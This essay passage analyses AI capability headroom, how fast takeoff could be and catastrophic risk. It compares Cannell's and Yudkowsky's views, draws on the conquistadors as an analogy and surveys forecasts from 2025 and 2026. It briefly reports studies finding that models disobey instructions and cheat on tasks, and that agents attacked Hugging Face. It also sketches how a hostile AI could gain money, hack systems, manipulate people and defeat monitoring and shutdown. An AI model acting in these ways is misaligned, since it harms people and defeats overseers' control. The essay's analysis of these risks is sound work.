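How much faster thinking would speed up biology depends on the task. Finding a new tool or guessing what a gene does may depend heavily on insight, so Amodei's tenfold speed-up is plausible there, though nobody has yet observed it. Testing a drug depends mostly on patients, and faster thinking doesn't shorten a trial that has to follow them for five years. A much better drug would need a smaller trial because its benefit would be easier to see, but slow side effects would still take time to appear.

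Particle physics is among the fields that faster thinking would speed up least. Theorists already have more ideas than they can test, and the next large collider will take decades to plan, pay for and build. A faster thinker might design a cheaper collider, but would still have to wait for its tunnel to be built.

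## What the headroom means for catastrophic risk

AI has plenty of room to improve on human ability, and in some fields it is improving fast. Whether it will cause a catastrophe, such as AI systems taking power from people or killing most of them, also depends on how fast its ability rises and how far ahead of people it has to be before it is dangerous. Writers on both sides of the 12-watt argument often treat these questions as one.

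How far AI can improve is a separate question from how fast it improves. Suppose AI ability, on whatever scale, doubles every six months until it hits a limit. If the headroom is a factor of a thousand, AI reaches the limit after ten doublings, or five years. If it is a factor of a million, AI needs twenty doublings, or ten years. Nobody could tell the two cases apart during the first five years. If AI becomes dangerous after three doublings, it is equally dangerous in both cases after eighteen months.

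### Cannell's argument for a slow takeoff

Cannell argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that a takeoff within days would need a sudden gain of several orders of magnitude in software, chip efficiency or the number of chips an AI controls. He thinks that if the brain is efficient, evolution and AI researchers have already found most of the good methods. New chips take months or years to make, so the AI would have to take over existing ones.

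He estimated how much the AI could improve this way. By his count, the world had fewer than a million high-end GPUs in 2023, which together could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP a day. He assumed that an AI improves by retraining itself, and that each new level takes about ten times as much computing as the one before. If the human-level AI took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, reaching the next level would take ten days on all of those GPUs. If it took only 10²⁴, the AI could advance two levels in little more than a day, and a third would take another ten days.

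The supply of chips has since outgrown this calculation. The AI chips that Broadcom alone shipped in one quarter of 2026 could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about six days. Cannell expected such growth to change his numbers, but he thinks a takeoff becomes harder each year it doesn't happen, because people gain better AI that they can use to compete.

A bigger weakness in Cannell's argument about takeoff speed is that the first human-level AI may be far from the best possible design, even if the brain is close to it. An AI that needs 100 times as much computation as a person to learn the same things could improve a hundredfold just by catching up with the brain. If methods improve between twofold and tenfold a year, as most estimates suggest, that would take two to seven years, or less if AI speeds up the research. Cannell's argument is therefore stronger against a takeoff lasting days than against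 one lasting a few years.

*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* argues that a slow takeoff isn't safe. It predicts that most people would die because they could no longer afford the technology that would keep them alive. AI would take most of the better-paid intellectual work, while people would stay useful for longer in physical work, as efficient general-purpose robots. An AI doesn't age, so it could wait while it gradually outcompeted them. Extinction is also possible in a slow takeoff, but governments would have much longer than in a fast one to notice what was happening and share out the income.

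### Yudkowsky's argument for a sudden lead

Yudkowsky believes the opposite, that the brain's hardware and software both leave a great deal of room for improvement. In his view, an AI that could redesign itself would quickly make those improvements and pull far ahead of everyone else. The mathematician I. J. Good had earlier suggested that a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter one, which could build a smarter one still. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identifies the main issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, or how much ability an AI gains when it applies its existing ability to improving itself.

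A takeoff accelerates only if the returns from each improvement are high enough for the next one to take less time. Plenty of headroom makes further improvements possible but doesn't show that the returns are that high.

Both men agree on why speed matters. Cannell writes that a takeoff in hours or days would be the most dangerous kind, because people couldn't learn from a failure and try again. He considers such a takeoff possible but unlikely.

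### How much superiority is enough?

Someone can accept everything Cannell says about the brain and still expect AI to be dangerous. Habryka, who proposed the factory-sized brain, also objected that exploiting inefficiency in the brain's design is only one of many ways an AI could become much smarter than people, along with larger data centres and faster clock speeds. Each AI also doesn't need to be much smarter than a person to be dangerous. A hundred thousand copies of a skilled hacker would be a serious threat even if none were better than the best human hacker.

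In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that clear superiority in one or two respects may be enough for a decisive advantage, and that small advantages can compound quickly. Their example is the Spanish conquistadors, who came to dominate other societies despite having the same kind of brain as the people they defeated.

Two small Spanish forces won victories over large empires in the 16th century, though neither won by cleverness alone. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the capital of the Aztec Empire, which ruled several million people, fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men.

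Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520, killed the ruler who had just driven the Spaniards out, and left the city much weaker when they came back. An epidemic had probably killed the previous Inca emperor too, and his sons had just fought a civil war over the succession when the Spaniards arrived. Nobody planned these epidemics, and an AI couldn't count on the same luck, though it might help someone make a biological weapon. Cannell concedes that it might, but expects humanity to be very hard to wipe out that way.

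Cortés also had help from the Aztecs' local enemies. In the final siege, tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and others fought beside fewer than a thousand Spaniards. This part of the story applies fairly well to AI. Cortés won by joining one side of an existing quarrel, and an AI that was still weak might do the same with rival companies or states. It would then depend on its allies, at least for a while.

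The conquest of Malacca, a port in what is now Malaysia, is a better test because people there had long been exposed to the same diseases as Europeans. The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque captured it in 1511 with about 1,200 men. Ships and guns clearly gave a large advantage even without an epidemic. But the Portuguese in Asia mostly held ports and forts rather than taking over whole empires, as the Spaniards did in the Americas.

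The Europeans also had a large advantage in steel, horses and ocean-going ships, which came from thousands of years of separate development. An AI built today starts with the same science as its opponents, who have AI of their own, so it would first have to build up a lead. Cortés could also get reinforcements by sea, whereas an AI's chips and power supply are in buildings that other people own. The famous expeditions are the ones that succeeded, but others failed. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched about 300 men into Florida, and only four survived. The conquests show that a small force can sometimes defeat a large society without being more intelligent, but they are poor evidence of how large a lead an AI would need.

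### Aims, access and defences

The headroom limits what an AI could do but doesn't determine what it would try to do. Yudkowsky expects AI minds to be very different from human ones, with aims that leave no room for people. Cannell answers that language models learn from human writing, so they partly copy human minds, including weaknesses such as giving in to flattery and struggling to multiply large numbers. He thinks this refutes the claim that AI will have alien aims by default, but adds that AI is still dangerous because people are dangerous. People could also give an obedient AI harmful orders.

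The best evidence about AI models' aims comes from watching what the models do, which no measurement of the brain's efficiency could reveal. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) describes a University of Cambridge study by 22 researchers, some of them at Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. They report that models still disobey instructions and cheat on tasks, and they discuss an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

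A hostile AI would also need to affect the physical world. It could earn or steal money, break into computers and pay or trick people into working for it. But if it crippled civilisation, it would soon lose the power grid and the factories that make spare parts. Some sceptics conclude that it would have to automate much of the economy first, which would take years and be hard to hide. Their critics answer that chips and solar panels last for decades, so a few robots might keep some of them running while the AI slowly rebuilt the rest. Whether the robots could do all the repairs is an engineering question, and we can't answer it just by showing that AI has more headroom.

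Finally, the defences would have to fail. Developers can test models before using them, watch them while they work and shut them down. Other AI systems can look for attacks, though systems trained in similar ways may miss the same attacks.

To illustrate how these conditions combine with invented numbers, suppose AI has a 90 percent chance of becoming capable enough, a 30 percent chance of having harmful aims, a 50 percent chance of getting the physical access it needs, and then a 50 percent chance of defeating the defences. The chance of catastrophe is then about 7 percent. If AI were certain to become capable enough, that would rise only to 7.5 percent. But a more capable AI would also be better at gaining access and defeating defences. If both of those chances also rose to 90 percent, the total would be 24 percent. It could not exceed 30 percent unless harmful aims became more likely.

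Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold at the point where AI doubles the company's rate of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed that threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

### Takeoff estimates from 2025 and 2026

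Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presented one of the best-known fast scenarios in April 2025. In it, AI passes human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028, because AI has taken over the research that improves it. Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, later built a more careful model, which they explain in *AI Futures Model* (2025).

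The model's takeoff depends mainly on research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Better taste speeds up research, while the remaining ideas get harder to find. The model compares the two effects by calculating how long each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes relative to the one before. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, ten doublings take 13 months. At 1.2 times as long, they take almost nine years.

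The group's middle estimate of the ratio was 1.2. In 38 percent of its simulations the doublings got faster, and in 17 percent the ratio was below 0.7. The full model also includes growth in chips and automated coding, which shortens the slow case considerably. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, estimated a 30 percent chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60 percent chance of doing so in under three years. The model had given 26 and 43 percent with his settings, but he raised both, mostly because it leaves out AI's effect on chip-making and the wider economy.

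Several forecasters then came to expect faster progress because METR found that Anthropic's AI was improving about twice as fast as before. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much research work must have sped up to cause this. AI improves through both more computing power and better methods, so if better methods alone account for the doubling, they must be improving about 2 to 3 times as fast as before. Finding those methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, research work has to speed up by the square of that figure, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 times because the easy ideas run out sooner.

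If the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but wasn't part of the study. The result depends heavily on giving research work and experiments equal weight. If research work counted for a third and experiments for two thirds, the same gain would need 8 to 27 times as much work. Each further speed-up would also be harder to get, because extra thinking would do less to make up for a shortage of chips.

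Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect an AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast put the chance of the acceleration they infer from METR's report below 4 percent. By contrast, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. It also criticises the larger model as too sensitive, because changing one assumption can move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

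| Forecast | Result | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, April 2025 | Human level in mid-2027, superintelligence by early 2028 | AI greatly speeds up its own improvement |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated coding to superintelligence: 30% in under one year, 60% in under three | The model plus personal adjustments |
| METR, February 2026 | 99% of AI research automated in about 2032 | A simple model, made before the study of Anthropic |
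| Cambridge study, September 2026 | Progress ten times as fast after about 18 months | Nothing slows the process |
| Cotra, November 2026 | Superintelligence within a year | The recent acceleration compounds |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35 to 65% chance of AI that beats top experts at nearly everything before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |

These forecasts aren't independent, because several rely on the same measurements from one company and the forecasters discuss each other's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Naam's figures for tasks inside OpenAI and Google suggest that benchmarks overstate how far AI has advanced.

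In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half and thinks some people are overreacting. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, who sees a "reasonable chance" of a disaster with mass deaths or an overthrown government in six months. According to the article, his view is an outlier even among people who worry about extreme risks, most of whom expect such dangers in a few years.

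### How much warning people would get

If AI's next gains need new power stations and chip factories, outsiders can watch the construction and have years to respond. They have much less time if there is a hardware overhang, because the chips already exist. Kokotajlo suspects that takeoff could be faster if it comes later, because more chips will exist by then. If he is right, slowing AI research while chip production continues could give people more time before takeoff but less time during it.

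Some overhangs involve knowledge, such as undiscovered flaws in widely used software. An AI that finds one can attack immediately, but defenders who find the same flaw still have to get everyone to install the repair. Developing a technology such as nanotechnology would leave more signs, because it needs new instruments and many experiments.

The Cambridge researchers estimate that training a new large model takes three months or more, which makes a takeoff within days unlikely unless an AI can improve without full retraining. But Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that when each model arrives sooner, developers have less time to check it before it helps build the next.

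Competition could shorten the checks further. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) describes a show of hands that Kokotajlo took among about a hundred people, roughly 40 percent of them from leading AI companies. He asked how far ahead of its rivals a company would be when it fully automated its research, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. The typical answers were that the company would lead by three months and give up a third of that, which leaves one month for extra safety work. If progress were ten times as fast as now, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

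### Large headroom, low risk and large benefits

Drexler, whose assemblers are the usual example of what a superintelligence might build, expects AI to go far beyond human ability. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that it can do so as a collection of services, each with a limited task, without any single system that pursues long-term aims of its own. One service could design a machine and another could look for faults in the design. This is a coherent way to combine high headroom with low risk, but customers want agents that work for days without supervision, and companies are already selling them.

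Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on control. They argue that an AI's power depends on what people allow it to do, so companies and regulators can limit its power even if they can't limit its intelligence. These limits work best when progress is slow enough for rules and monitoring to keep up, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to be.

Others value the headroom for the benefits it could bring. Amodei hopes that AI will prevent nearly all natural infectious disease, eliminate most cancers and perhaps double the human lifespan. Large numbers of AIs no better than today's researchers could contribute, but he is counting on systems more capable than Nobel laureates. The AI Futures Project wants such benefits too. Qubit reports that the project's members put the chance of misaligned AI (AI whose aims conflict with human ones) causing extinction at between 10 and 30 percent, and that their plan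 for avoiding this is meant to lead to a flourishing future. Much of their disagreement with AI companies is therefore about how fast to develop more capable AI.

Delaying AI does harm if its benefits are real. About 60 million people die each year. Even if AI could prevent all those deaths, a year's delay that lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save more lives on average than it lost, because 1 percent of eight billion people is 80 million. If the delay lowered the chance by only half a point, it would save 40 million lives on average, fewer than it lost, at least counting only people alive today. Nobody knows how much a year's delay would lower the risk.
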